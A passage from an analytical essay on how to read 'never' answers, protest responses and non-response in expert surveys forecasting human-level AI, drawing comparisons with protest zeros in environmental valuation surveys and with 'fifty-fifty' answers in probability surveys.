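Some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were annoyed. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and error), wrote that the questions "betray naïveté" and "invite us not to think carefully". He objected, for instance, that the questions compared machines with humans who have no machines to help them. An anonymous respondent wrote "Boring questionnaire", and Bridget Cooper was "not sure of the value of all this guessing".

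No commenter on the PT-AI page says that they ticked "never" in protest. The irritated commenters weren't necessarily sceptics. Sutton has spent his career trying to make machines learn, and Cooper writes of jobs that machines might take "if and when" HLMI emerges. The comments show that people had a motive to give protest answers, but not that anyone did. Some of the angriest people, such as Dreyfus, refused to fill in the form and so could not have left a comment.

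A 2016 poll gave respondents a more obvious target for criticism. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to check the surveys that Bostrom cites in *Superintelligence*. On his behalf, the AAAI, the main professional association for AI researchers in the United States, sent one question to 193 of its fellows, who are elected for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question began by naming Bostrom and giving his definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", then asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied.

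| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The 25% in Etzioni's survey is not comparable with the 4% who ticked "never" for the 50% probability on Müller and Bostrom's form. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is a much higher bar than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, and he didn't ask the fellows to assume that science continues undisturbed. Each fellow gave one answer and no probability, as in the Dartmouth votes, so a "never" didn't have to mean certainty.

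Etzioni published some of the fellows' remarks, and Brown repeats several in *A.I. Experts*, a news report on the poll. One fellow expected superintelligence to take "Way, way, way more than 25 years", and added, "Centuries most likely. But not never." This person evidently noticed that the third option covered both 2045 and 2600, and didn't want a prediction of a very long wait to be mistaken for a claim that superintelligence will never arrive. Another wrote that programs can compete with humans at a single purpose, but that the world isn't neatly divided into single problems. That argument is as consistent with "more than 25 years" as it is with "never".

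A third fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and likened him to Donald Trump. The comment shows Pruitt's attitude, directed at the person named in the question. Brown doesn't report which option this fellow chose, so some of the 20 "never" answers may have been objections to Bostrom himself. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for quoting the comparison.

Etzioni's critics thought he had also misread the dated answers. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell object that he treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and inferred that few experts see AI as a threat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, and he says Etzioni completely misconstrued his response. Dafoe and Russell remark that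 Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That would also have been wrong, because a fellow could choose a dated option while giving superintelligence only a 60% chance of ever arriving.

### People with no forecast to give

One anonymous commenter on Müller and Bostrom's survey, who studies AI to help people improve their own intelligence, wrote, "I have no interest or opinion about the above questions." This person still submitted the form, but any dates or "never" ticks on it would not have been forecasts.

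Mate Toth wrote that progress is non-linear and so unpredictable, which makes the questions "kind of meaningless, but of course I don't know". Unlike Hayes, who rejects the concept, Toth doesn't object to the definition of HLMI, and his reason concerns prediction. Robert Wenzel thought it nearly impossible to say when AGI will come. He had seen no significant progress since the 1990s, but he believed that an outsider might create AGI more or less by accident and hoped to be there to see it.

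Kruel's interviewees could say "I don't know" because his email had no boxes to tick. Hector Levesque, who works on knowledge representation, replied "No idea" when asked for dates, but still rated as "Good" the chance that a human-level system would quickly become superhuman. David Plaisted also had no idea how long it would take, and said that human-level intelligence always arrives later than people think it will. Some researchers declined to answer Kruel's questions. One said that their employer's policies prohibited taking part, and another didn't feel well informed enough to express a firm opinion in public, but might be more forthcoming "in private in a bar".

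Brandon Rohrer, a robotics researcher, told Kruel that he had no defensible or scientific answer to any of the questions, but he gave 2032, 2052 and 2072, which he called wild guesses. Dropping the "never" answers to remove non-committal responses from a survey might exclude a few people like Sato, but people like Rohrer would stay in the averages because their guesses look the same as everybody else's forecasts.

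### Reasons attached to forecasts

The largest recent collection of written reasons comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose members answer repeated rounds of questions about AI and explain their forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations to find out why some members forecast fast progress and others slow progress. Because the members are giving reasons for a probability, their explanations add mainly to the evidence for the considered reading.

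In their results across all the questions, about half of the variation comes from experts' uncertainty within their own forecasts and about half from disagreement between experts. If the same holds for forecasts about HLMI, much of the doubt comes from people who expect it but aren't sure, a position Kuipers's argument supports, rather than from a separate group who think it can't happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in 2026, the panel also forecast when AGI will arrive and which factors will enable or block it. A panellist who names a specific obstacle gives a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive, which Brandt could do more easily than Lemaire or Sato. People like Pruitt are less likely to be on the panel, because they would probably not join a group that repeatedly makes forecasts about AI.

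## Checking "never" against other answers and refusals

Most people who answer "never" leave no comment, but nearly all of them answer other questions on the same form. An analyst can check whether those answers are consistent with the "never". Inconsistent answers need careful interpretation, because people who are doing their best to forecast also contradict themselves.

### "No method will ever contribute"

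Müller and Bostrom opened their questionnaire by asking which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could tick any number of items on a list that included cognitive science, faster hardware and swarm intelligence. The last item was "No method will ever contribute to this aim", and about 30 people, or 17.8%, ticked it.

Taken literally, this claim is stronger than "never", since a method could contribute to a goal that nobody ever reaches. Anyone who believed it should have ticked "never" for all three percentages in the next question. But only 2 people did so at 10%, and only 7 at 50%. So at least 23 of the 30 people who had ruled out every way of reaching HLMI then either named a year for a 50% chance of it or left that field blank.

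Dislike of the listed methods isn't a very convincing explanation, because the list had two items for people who thought HLMI possible but the named approaches hopeless. One was for methods known to at least one investigator, which 23.7% ticked, and the other was for methods "currently completely unknown", which 32.5% ticked.

A loose reading is more plausible. Respondents ticked nearly five items each on average, so many of them evidently expected progress to come from several directions. They could have taken the last item to mean "no single method will do it" and ticked it alongside three or four others. Researchers can check this in Müller and Bostrom's raw data. People who ticked "no method" would also have ticked several approaches if the loose reading is right, but nothing else if they rejected the goal.

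Ticking "no method" was also a very easy way to express doubt, since the item came in the first question and required no number. Ziemke wanted a milder option for people who merely doubted that anyone would achieve HLMI. Without one, they had only this blunt statement to tick. Such a person might then have entered years for 10% and 50%, and "never" for 90%. The 28 people who ticked "never" at 90% may largely be the same people as the 30 who ticked "no method". Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the chosen methods and the predicted dates. However, they left "never" ticks out of their average dates, and if they also left them out of this comparison, they would have missed such an overlap.

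The lack of differences between groups also counts against taking the tick literally. Müller and Bostrom found that their four groups differed significantly on only one item, whole brain emulation. People who had attended a conference on building AGI were therefore not significantly less likely than the philosophers to rule out every method. If the ticks reflected real disbelief, there should have been a clear gap between these groups. With only 26 to 72 members in each group, a significance test could have missed a moderate gap. Still, it seems most likely that most of the 30 ticked it as an easy way to express doubt, and it would be wrong to report that 18% of experts think HLMI is unattainable.

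### Zeros on a question that assumes HLMI exists

Müller and Bostrom's third question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30. Respondents chose from a menu that started at 0%. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30.

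A zero for 2 years is unremarkable, since many people expect the next step to take a while. A zero for 30 years is more surprising. Someone who has just entered three dates for HLMI probably means that machines would stall at roughly human level, but someone who ticked "never" three times has more likely rejected the assumption that HLMI will exist. Pruitt, who rejects the whole exercise, might do this.

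By his own account, Bishop did this too, for considered reasons. The probability of superintelligence given HLMI is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of HLMI. For someone like him, who puts HLMI at exactly 0%, that is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. To follow the instruction, a convinced sceptic must imagine a world they think can't exist, and some will enter zero because it seems the honest answer. Three "never" ticks followed by two zeros therefore show thorough rejection of HLMI, but we can't tell from them whether the respondent had contempt for the survey or a firm belief about machines.

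The fourth question may be more useful for that. Respondents divided 100% among five possible impacts of HLMI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the form showed the total in red until it reached 100%. Someone in a hurry could put everything on "more or less neutral". A person who ticked "never" and then entered 15%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 10% took trouble over a scenario they don't expect, so they probably don't hold the questionnaire in contempt.

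### Individual answers from 2022

Grace's team put the individual answers to its 2022 survey online, with the comments redacted. The file has a row for each person who opened the survey. Of the first 97 people, 60 reached the page with the HLMI question. Most of the others left before that or got questions about occupations instead. Of the 60, 53 filled in all three fields, 3 filled in one or two, and 4 entered nothing. One person typed "never". The file lists people in batches, so these 97 are not a random sample, and the proportions may differ in the rest of the file.

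The person who typed "never", in row 38, entered 20 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and "never" for both 50% and 90%. At face value, they give HLMI a 10% chance by 2042 and less than a 50% chance of ever arriving. That view is coherent, because someone might think that present methods will either produce HLMI within a few decades or turn out to be a dead end.

This person's later answers support the face-value reading. Told to assume that HLMI will exist, they gave a 0% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of it, and 5% within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, they answered 0% and 1% for the same periods. These are very sceptical answers, but a person entering zeros in protest would have no reason to choose 5% for one question and 1% for the other. The answers seem sincere, although the respondent spent 44 seconds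 on the HLMI page and finished the whole survey in six minutes, when most people who completed it took more than ten.

Some people who gave very distant dates are harder to interpret. One entered 50, 500 and 2,500 years, but gave a 50% chance of dramatic further advances within two years of HLMI and a 95% chance within thirty. This suggests they took HLMI seriously and expected a long wait, rather than meaning "never". Another entered 500, 5,000 and 50,000 years, and put the chances of those advances at 1% and 2%. This person's dates go up by a factor of ten each time, as though they were choosing big round numbers to mean "absurdly far off".

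Some of the three people who left fields empty may have meant "never", since the form didn't offer it as an option and they may not have thought of typing it. One of them entered a single number, 50, and was about as sceptical on the later questions as the person who typed "never". But another also left a blank on a later question about what would follow HLMI, where "never" wouldn't have been a natural answer. That person may leave a field empty instead of typing zero.

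The published curves show none of this detail. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts produce the curves by fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions, and that both steps involve judgement calls. Row 38 shows how much can depend on those calls. If the analyst replaces both "never" answers with 100,000,000 years, the person appears to have given the same date for a 50% chance and a 90% chance, which no smoothly rising curve can fit.

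People also give very large numbers for milestones that are much easier to define. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people how long it would be before machines could routinely prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. The median answer for a 90% chance was 45 years, but one person answered 60,000 years. That question largely avoids the vagueness Lemaire objects to, so an extreme number is not in itself a sign that somebody rejects the idea of HLMI.

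Zhang and colleagues give a reason not to suspect a protest answer when someone says "never" for HLMI but gives early dates for narrower tasks. They found no statistically significant correlation between people's 50% dates for HLMI and their 50% dates for milestones such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. If people who expect HLMI soon don't reliably expect the other milestones soon, a "never" for HLMI next to early dates for the others isn't unusual.

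### Every task and every occupation

The largest inconsistency in AI Impacts' surveys is between two questions that should have nearly the same answer, one about HLMI, which covers every task, and one about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents put it decades later.

Portfolio reports the HLMI dates for each round but the full automation date only for the latest one, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The earlier full automation dates come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

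| Survey fielded | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved closer, and the gap between them has nearly halved but is still 56 years. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may explain part of it.

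The 2022 questionnaire defined full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation, and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain a delay, since employers take time to adopt machines, but it isn't part of the questionnaire's definition. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

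The order of the questions may matter more. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, the 2022 form asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last machines could take over. Their answers included priests, philosophers, politicians, lawyers and hairdressers. Someone who has just considered whether a machine could be a priest will probably give a later date than someone who has read only the abstract phrase "every task".

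In the 2022 data, each person received either the HLMI question or the occupation questions, not both. The gap between 2059 and 2164 is therefore a difference between two randomly chosen groups, and no individual contradicted themselves. If wording can move the date for a 50% chance by a century, it can surely also push some people below 90% for the chance that the milestone ever arrives, which changes their answer from a year to "never". A "never" about full automation shouldn't count as a "never" about HLMI, even though the definitions are so close.

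Some respondents contradict themselves within the occupation questions. Of the first 97 people in the 2022 file, 20 answered that set completely. Three of those 20 gave full automation an earlier date or a higher probability than the automation of an occupation they had just named as one of the last to be automated. One, for instance, gave a 0% chance that machines could replace politicians within 50 years, then a 30% chance that they could replace everybody in the same period. All three entered numbers throughout and showed no sign of protest. Since such contradictions also occur in ordinary answers, one inconsistency next to a "never" is weak evidence that the "never" was insincere.

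### The same people three years later

Someone who answers "never" might also answer differently on another day. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey, which let them check how stable people's answers are. They received 84 replies and could match 49 to the earlier answers. These people saw the same definition of HLMI and the same question format both times.

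The date for a 50% chance of HLMI across the whole group moved from 2062 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues found this change was not statistically significant, probably because the group was so small. The results differed between the two question formats. The 27 people who answered with dates hardly changed their forecasts. Their median wait for a 50% chance went from 47 years to 40, and for a 90% chance from 97 to 100. The 22 people who answered with probabilities became much more doubtful. Their median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, and a test on this group alone found the fall statistically significant.

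The groups are small and the formats differ, so that contrast is weak evidence. But the second group shows that doubt can grow considerably in three years. Its median answer allowed a probability of at most 78% that HLMI never arrives in 2016, and at most 90% in 2019. If the form had included a "never" box, more of these people might have ticked it the second time, even if none of them had started using it to protest the question.

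The answers from the 27 who gave dates were unstable in another way. Their mean wait for a 90% chance fell from 11,315 years in 2016 to 625 in 2019, while the median barely changed. Half the group answered 97 years or less in 2016, so at least one person must have entered more than 23,000 years to produce that year's mean. If a single person was responsible for the high mean, their answer was close to 300,000 years. In 2019, all 27 answers added up to less than 17,000 years, so that person must have entered a smaller number.

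These tables probably contain no typed "never" that the researchers had replaced with 100,000,000 years, since a single one would have raised the mean to at least 3.7 million. So they can't show whether a "never" is as unstable as an enormous number. But if the two express a similar attitude, as they seem to for some people in the 2022 data, an analyst shouldn't assume that someone who wrote "never" once would write it again.

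### People who refuse to answer

Some of the firmest sceptics aren't in the data because they refused to answer. Hubert Dreyfus gave a keynote at the 2011 conference whose participants Müller and Bostrom surveyed as their philosophy group. He told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided, because it ignored the failure of all work in AI. They quote him, with his permission, as typical of one kind of refusal.

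They had reason to worry about people like him, because response rates differed greatly between groups. The reply rate was 65% for people from the AGI conferences, 49% for the philosophy group, 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. The AGI group made up a fifth of those invited but supplied 72 of the 170 responses.

To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy group and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Two of the highly cited authors and one philosopher did. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's average. The philosopher's date for a 90% chance was 169 years later than the group's median but 2 years earlier than its mean, which a few very distant dates had pulled up. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had "found no support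 for the worry" that non-respondents expect HLMI later, but noted that the sample was too small for confidence.

The follow-up couldn't have found much support in any case, because the three people who eventually answered were presumably those who minded the questionnaire least, and the other 25 still didn't answer. The survey's "never" count also depends heavily on the people who didn't respond. If one in ten of the 379 non-respondents would have ticked "never" for all three percentages, including them would add 38 people to the 2 who ticked it at 10%, and the share would rise from 1.2% to about 7%.

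AI Impacts has published much more about its non-respondents. In 2023, 15% of the people it contacted took the survey. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding free-text, demographic and follow-up questions, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page. The most-skipped question asked for the number of years until machines could replace AI researchers, and 90% of the people who saw it answered.

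People were most likely to skip a question that asked for a date, perhaps because some had no forecast to give. Sato, for example, would probably invent a number or move on. Researchers may also find it particularly hard to guess about their own job. Skipping can't account for many missing "never" answers, because even if everyone who skipped that question would have written "never", they would be only 10% of those who saw it.

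Far more "never" views could be missing among the people who didn't begin the survey. AI Impacts argues that strong opinions about AI risk probably don't drive people away, because the invitation doesn't mention risk. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and human extinction came up only on the third page. That is a reasonable defence of the survey's results on risk but a weaker one of its dates, because someone who thinks forecasting AI is futile can tell from the invitation that the survey isn't for them. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and in the 2022 survey the first questions were about timing.

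In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. One objected to its use in arguing for slower AI progress, and the other thought long-term risks drew attention away from systemic problems. Neither reason implies a belief that HLMI will never arrive. Someone might even decline because they expect HLMI soon and dislike the politics around it.

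Other people missing from the survey would probably have made its forecasts earlier. AI Impacts found in 2023 that researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely to respond, and that those who did expected HLMI sooner than others. The response rate fell to 10% in the latest round, with 2,052 replies, of which the researchers analysed 1,580. According to Portfolio, the researchers think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues the survey draws on. The survey may therefore be short of both confident forecasters and people like Dreyfus, and nobody knows which shortage is larger.

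### How refusals and "never" ticks trade places

The same person can end up as a "never" or as a non-respondent, depending on how the survey treats them. Müller and Bostrom urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise futile. Had their letter persuaded Dreyfus, he would very likely have ticked "never" three times, raising the number of "never" answers at 10% from 2 to 3. AI Impacts paid people $50 and sent several reminders, which may also bring in reluctant respondents, but its form had no "never" box.

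Suppose that of 100 researchers, 30 are willing to give dates for HLMI, 10 think the exercise is nonsense, and 60 are too busy to reply. If a survey team urges the 10 to respond and offers a "never" option, it gets 40 responses, a quarter of them "never". If it sends only a plain invitation, it hears from just the 30 and reports that no expert answered "never", even though the researchers' beliefs about HLMI are the same in both cases.

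Sato's category also depends on the form. If the form has a "never" box, Sato ticks it, and the survey appears to have almost no skipped questions. If it has only number fields, Sato skips the question, so the "never" count falls and the number of blanks rises. An analyst comparing the share of "never" answers in two surveys therefore needs to compare their response rates and blank fields too. Adding the blanks to the "never" answers gives a rough upper limit on how many respondents declined to name a date for any reason, but it leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation.

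## How other surveys identify protest answers and refusals to guess

Environmental economists use contingent valuation surveys to estimate the value of things nobody sells, such as a restored wetland. They describe the restoration and ask people how much they would pay for it. Some people answer zero because the wetland is worth nothing to them or because they can't afford to pay. Others answer zero because they think the polluters should pay or because they refuse to put a price on nature. Economists call the second group's answers protest zeros. Like "never", zero is at the end of its scale, and the number alone doesn't show whether it is a protest.

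### Asking people why they answered zero

Economists usually deal with this by asking people who answer zero to give a reason, and then deciding which reasons count as protest. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, put the question to people who offered money as well. They told 1,335 people in Germany, mostly from a university mailing list, the usual price of an animal product and asked how much more they would pay if the animals had better lives. Six eggs cost €1.32, for instance, and one question was how much more people would pay if farmers raised male chicks instead of killing them on their first day. These were the main reasons they gave for their answers to the four questions:

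| Reason | Average share of answers | Counted as protest |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare is a moral question that money can't regulate | 8.1% | Yes |
| The government should deal with it, not me | 5.2% | Yes |
| The question is too difficult, or I need more information | 3.9% | Yes |
| I can expect animal welfare and shouldn't have to pay for it | 1.0% | Yes |
| I guessed or invented the number | 3.8% | No |
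| Animal welfare is no goal for me | 1.7% | No |
| I already pay enough for food | 1.1% | No |

Another 57% said that animal welfare was really important and that they wanted to contribute. Most of the rest wrote their own reason, which Frey and Pirscher counted as a protest if it resembled a protest reason on the list.

An AI survey shouldn't copy this coding unchanged. It would count Sato's answer as a protest, along with Pruitt's, although Sato only finds the question too difficult and isn't objecting to anything. It would also count Brandon Rohrer as a valid respondent, although he admitted that the numbers he gave Kruel were wild guesses.

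The number of protesters a survey finds also depends on whom it asks for a reason. In Frey and Pirscher's survey, 32.3% of respondents gave a protest reason, but only 8.7% both gave one and answered zero, so nearly three quarters of the protesters had offered some money. Likewise, an AI researcher who objects to the questionnaire might still enter 2100, and a follow-up question put only to people who answered "never" would miss them.

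Frey and Pirscher also tested whether the list of reasons affects the amounts people give. They randomly assigned some respondents to see the list from the start, while others saw it only after entering zero or an unusually large sum. The amounts in the two groups did not differ significantly, so the list doesn't seem to bias people's answers.

### How much the protest share varies

Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, collected 254 samples from 157 studies. Protest answers made up about 18% of responses on average and 59% in the highest case. They also found that most studies did not adequately report how they identified and treated protest answers, which makes it hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the respondents and how much from the researchers' definitions.

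Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff (2010), in *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys*, analysed individual answers from 22,049 respondents across ten surveys. The protest share ranged from 3.1% in a survey about safe chicken fillets to 55.7% in one about protecting the Wadden Sea coast from rising water. Some of the surveys counted people who answered "don't know" when asked for their reason as protesters, and others didn't. Protests were less common when the survey concerned something people could already buy, and about 4 percentage points more common when respondents had to name an amount themselves. Mørkbak and colleagues call their results preliminary, and with only ten surveys it is hard to separate the effects of one design feature from those of another.

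An analyst therefore can't subtract a standard protest rate from the number of "never" answers. It is a coincidence that Meyerhoff and Liebe's 18% protest rate is close to the 16.5% of respondents who ticked "never" at the 90% probability level on Müller and Bostrom's form.

The protest share can also change over time. Uehara, Tsuge and Ota (2018), in *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea*, asked Japanese internet users in 1998 and 2015 whether they would donate a stated sum to each of three coastal projects. For a project to restore the natural beauty of the coastline, the protest share rose from 25.7% to 41.3%. The two samples were quite different, since personal internet access in Japan grew from 13% to 83% between the surveys.

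In that survey, no more than 4% of the protesters in any group said they didn't trust the survey. Most supported the project but objected to paying into a fund or to being personally responsible for it. Uehara and colleagues also counted as protesters people who said they opposed the programme itself, some of whom explained that they doubted it would work, for example because it was too small. That is a judgement about the project, and a person who holds it could sincerely refuse to pay anything.

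A follow-up question about "never" answers would face the same difficulty. A reason such as "machines don't really understand anything" could be a forecast or an objection to the concept, so unless the list of reasons separated the two, the analyst would still have to guess which one the respondent meant.

Economists also assume that someone who protests with a zero places some value on the wetland, so the true answer is above zero. AI researchers can't make a similar assumption about someone who protests with "never", because that person might privately expect HLMI in 2060 or might think it will never come.

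Müller and Bostrom didn't ask respondents who ticked "never" (28 ticks in all) to choose a reason, and Grace's team applied one rule to all the typed "never" answers in its 2023 data. Analysts therefore can't sort the "never" answers in either dataset by motive, though a smaller AI survey may have used a follow-up question to identify protest answers.

### What happens when analysts drop the protesters

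Economists usually delete protest zeros before they calculate an average. Suppose 60 people out of 100 offer €20 each for a wetland, 20 sincerely answer zero, and 20 protest by answering zero. Counting every zero as sincere gives an average of €12. Deleting the protest zeros gives €15, which is right only if the protesters value the wetland as much as everyone else on average. If they would pay €10 each, the correct average is €14.

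Treating a protest zero as sincere can only lower the average, because offers can't be negative, whereas deleting it can raise or lower the average. Studies that compared estimates with and without protesters have found different effects. Frey and Pirscher cite one in which including protesters raised the estimate by 46%, which is possible if many of them offered money, and another in which protest was associated with lower amounts.

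Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, warn that deleting protest answers can bias the sample if protesters differ from other respondents. They often do, though not always in the same way. Protesters had lower incomes both in Frey and Pirscher's survey and in the ten surveys that Mørkbak and colleagues combined. But those who protested with a zero in the German survey were younger than the other respondents, while in the combined surveys protest became more common with age.

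Some economists try to correct for the missing answers with a sample selection model, which estimates two equations together. One predicts a person's amount, y = xβ + ε, where x stands for characteristics such as income and ε for everything else that affects the amount. The other predicts whether the person gives a sincere amount at all, which happens when zγ + u is above zero. Here z is another set of characteristics and u is whatever else makes someone willing to answer. If ε and u are unrelated, deleting the protesters does no harm once the analyst has taken x into account. If they have a correlation ρ, the average amount among the people who remain is

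> xβ + ρσλ(zγ)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, and λ is a positive number that gets larger as a sincere answer becomes less likely. The last term is the bias from deletion. When ρ is positive, the people most willing to answer are also those who would pay more than their characteristics suggest, so the average is too high.

ρ can be hard to estimate. Strazzera, Genius and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of Willingness to Pay*, compared two ways of fitting such a model to data on forest recreation. Estimating both equations at once was computationally difficult. Estimating them in two steps was easier but is unreliable when the characteristics in x and z overlap too much for the model to separate their effects. *A Sample Selection Model for Protest Votes in Contingent Valuation Analyses* reports that the range of plausible values for the selection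 term is sometimes too wide to show whether there is any bias. It still recommends the model over leaving protesters out, because the final estimate then reflects this uncertainty.

Surveys of AI timelines don't provide enough information to use the model. The analyst would have to know which "never" answers were protests and find some characteristic that makes people protest without also affecting their forecast. A researcher's field, age and opinion of Nick Bostrom probably affect both. Even if all 28 "never" answers at 90% in Müller and Bostrom's survey were protests, 28 cases would be very few for estimating the correlation.

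### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "no idea"

People often answer 50% when they have no idea how likely something is. Several earlier surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, found a spike of answers at 50, which is far too high. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and De Bruin, 1999) reported two studies that traced the spike to the format of the question. When people had to come up with a number themselves, some apparently wrote 50 because they were thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", meaning that they had no idea. The spike vanished when people chose from a scale with the options set out.

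This evidence is indirect because it shows only that the format produced the extra 50s, and we have to infer what respondents meant by them. It would be more direct to ask everyone who answers 50 whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or simply don't know.

Removing the 50s wouldn't remove all the uninformative answers. *What can we learn from the fifties?* analyses forecasts of stock market returns from three waves of an American survey between 1999 and 2001. At least 65% of the 50s contained no information, but the 50s made up at most 70% of all the answers identified as uninformative. So if 100 people answered 50 and 65 of those answers were uninformative, at least 28 more uninformative answers would remain among the other numbers. The same is likely to be true of "never". Deleting the "never" answers might remove Sato, but it would leave people who wrote 2060 and have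 no more idea than Sato does.

*What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) proposed redistributing the excess 50% answers instead of deleting them. This is possible because 50% is in the middle of the scale, so an analyst can compare the number of people who chose it with the number who chose answers on either side. An analyst can't do the same for "never", because no answer lies beyond it. A large number of "never" answers might be an artefact of the form, or they might come from people who sincerely doubt that HLMI will come, and the shape of the distribution doesn't show which.

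The research on "fifty-fifty" applies more directly to fixed-year questions. If Sato has no opinion and is asked how likely HLMI is within 40 years, Sato may well enter 50%. The median answer to that question in AI Impacts' 2016 survey was 30%, so Sato would look like an optimist. On Müller and Bostrom's form, Sato could tick "never" for the same reason and look like an extreme sceptic.

Answers of 50% that mean "no idea" can't explain why people forecast HLMI later when asked for probabilities than when asked for dates. The median probability was 30%, so such answers would raise the group's estimate and make its forecast earlier. Most people also can't have been writing 50% to mean "no idea" about full automation of labour, since the median probability they gave in 2016 for it happening within 50 years was only 3%.

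### Offering "no opinion"

A survey could offer Sato a "don't know" box, but researchers disagree about whether that improves the data. Some think it does, because people without an opinion no longer have to make one up. Others think it leads people who do have an opinion to skip the work of expressing it. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that is just good enough to get through the question.

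Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, tested the two views with nine experiments in three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose "no opinion". Offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, so the results supported the satisficing view. Many polling organisations followed their advice and stopped offering it.

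Those interviews took place by telephone or face to face, around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the test online in 2022 with 4,810 Americans. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, but gave only a randomly chosen half a "don't know" option. Both groups could also skip any question. People without the "don't know" option skipped 10 of the 19,240 questions they were asked, or 0.05%. People with it gave no opinion 15% of the time. On the estate tax, which many people find hard to understand, 38.5% chose "don't know".

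Being allowed to skip a question therefore did not make up for the lack of a "don't know" box. One respondent who had no idea about the estate tax but had to answer anyway told Elkjær and Wlezien to treat the answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

The option changed the overall balance of support by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. It mattered more for people who knew little about politics. They split almost evenly on the estate tax without the option, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, which suggests that many had been guessing. The best-informed respondents' answers hardly changed.

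People who were offered "don't know" and didn't choose it were also more confident in their answers. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as evidence that offering "don't know" removes opinions that people don't really hold. But people with weak, genuine opinions are unsure too, so average confidence would also rise if they chose "don't know". The experiments support both explanations to some extent, depending on how much people know about the subject.

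AI researchers left about 4% of the questions they saw unanswered in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, roughly eighty times the rate among Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents, who came from a paid online panel. An analyst can therefore learn more from a blank left by an AI researcher, although some researchers with no forecast probably still enter a number.

AI researchers are also highly educated, so these surveys include few of the less educated people whom Krosnick and colleagues found most likely to choose "no opinion". Knowing a subject may make people less likely to protest, too. In the surveys that Mørkbak and colleagues combined, people who knew more about what they were valuing were about 4 percentage points less likely to protest. But researchers can know how to train a neural network without knowing when machines will be able to do every job. On that question, an expert may be more like someone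 guessing about the estate tax than a well-informed voter.

Experts also have professional reputations to protect. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes experts' reluctance to express uncertainty as understandable, and notes that even some weather forecasters, whose profession routinely gives probabilities of rain, would rather say less about how much they know. An AI researcher may find it more embarrassing to answer "don't know" about AI than a member of the public would about the estate tax, and may prefer "never" because it sounds like a judgement.

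## Deciding whether "never" counts as probability of no arrival

If analysts knew why each person answered "never", they could count the considered answers and set the others aside. Most AI surveys didn't include a question about reasons, so analysts have to decide how to treat these answers without knowing the motives behind them. They can leave the answers out, but that isn't a neutral choice.

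### The arguments for and against

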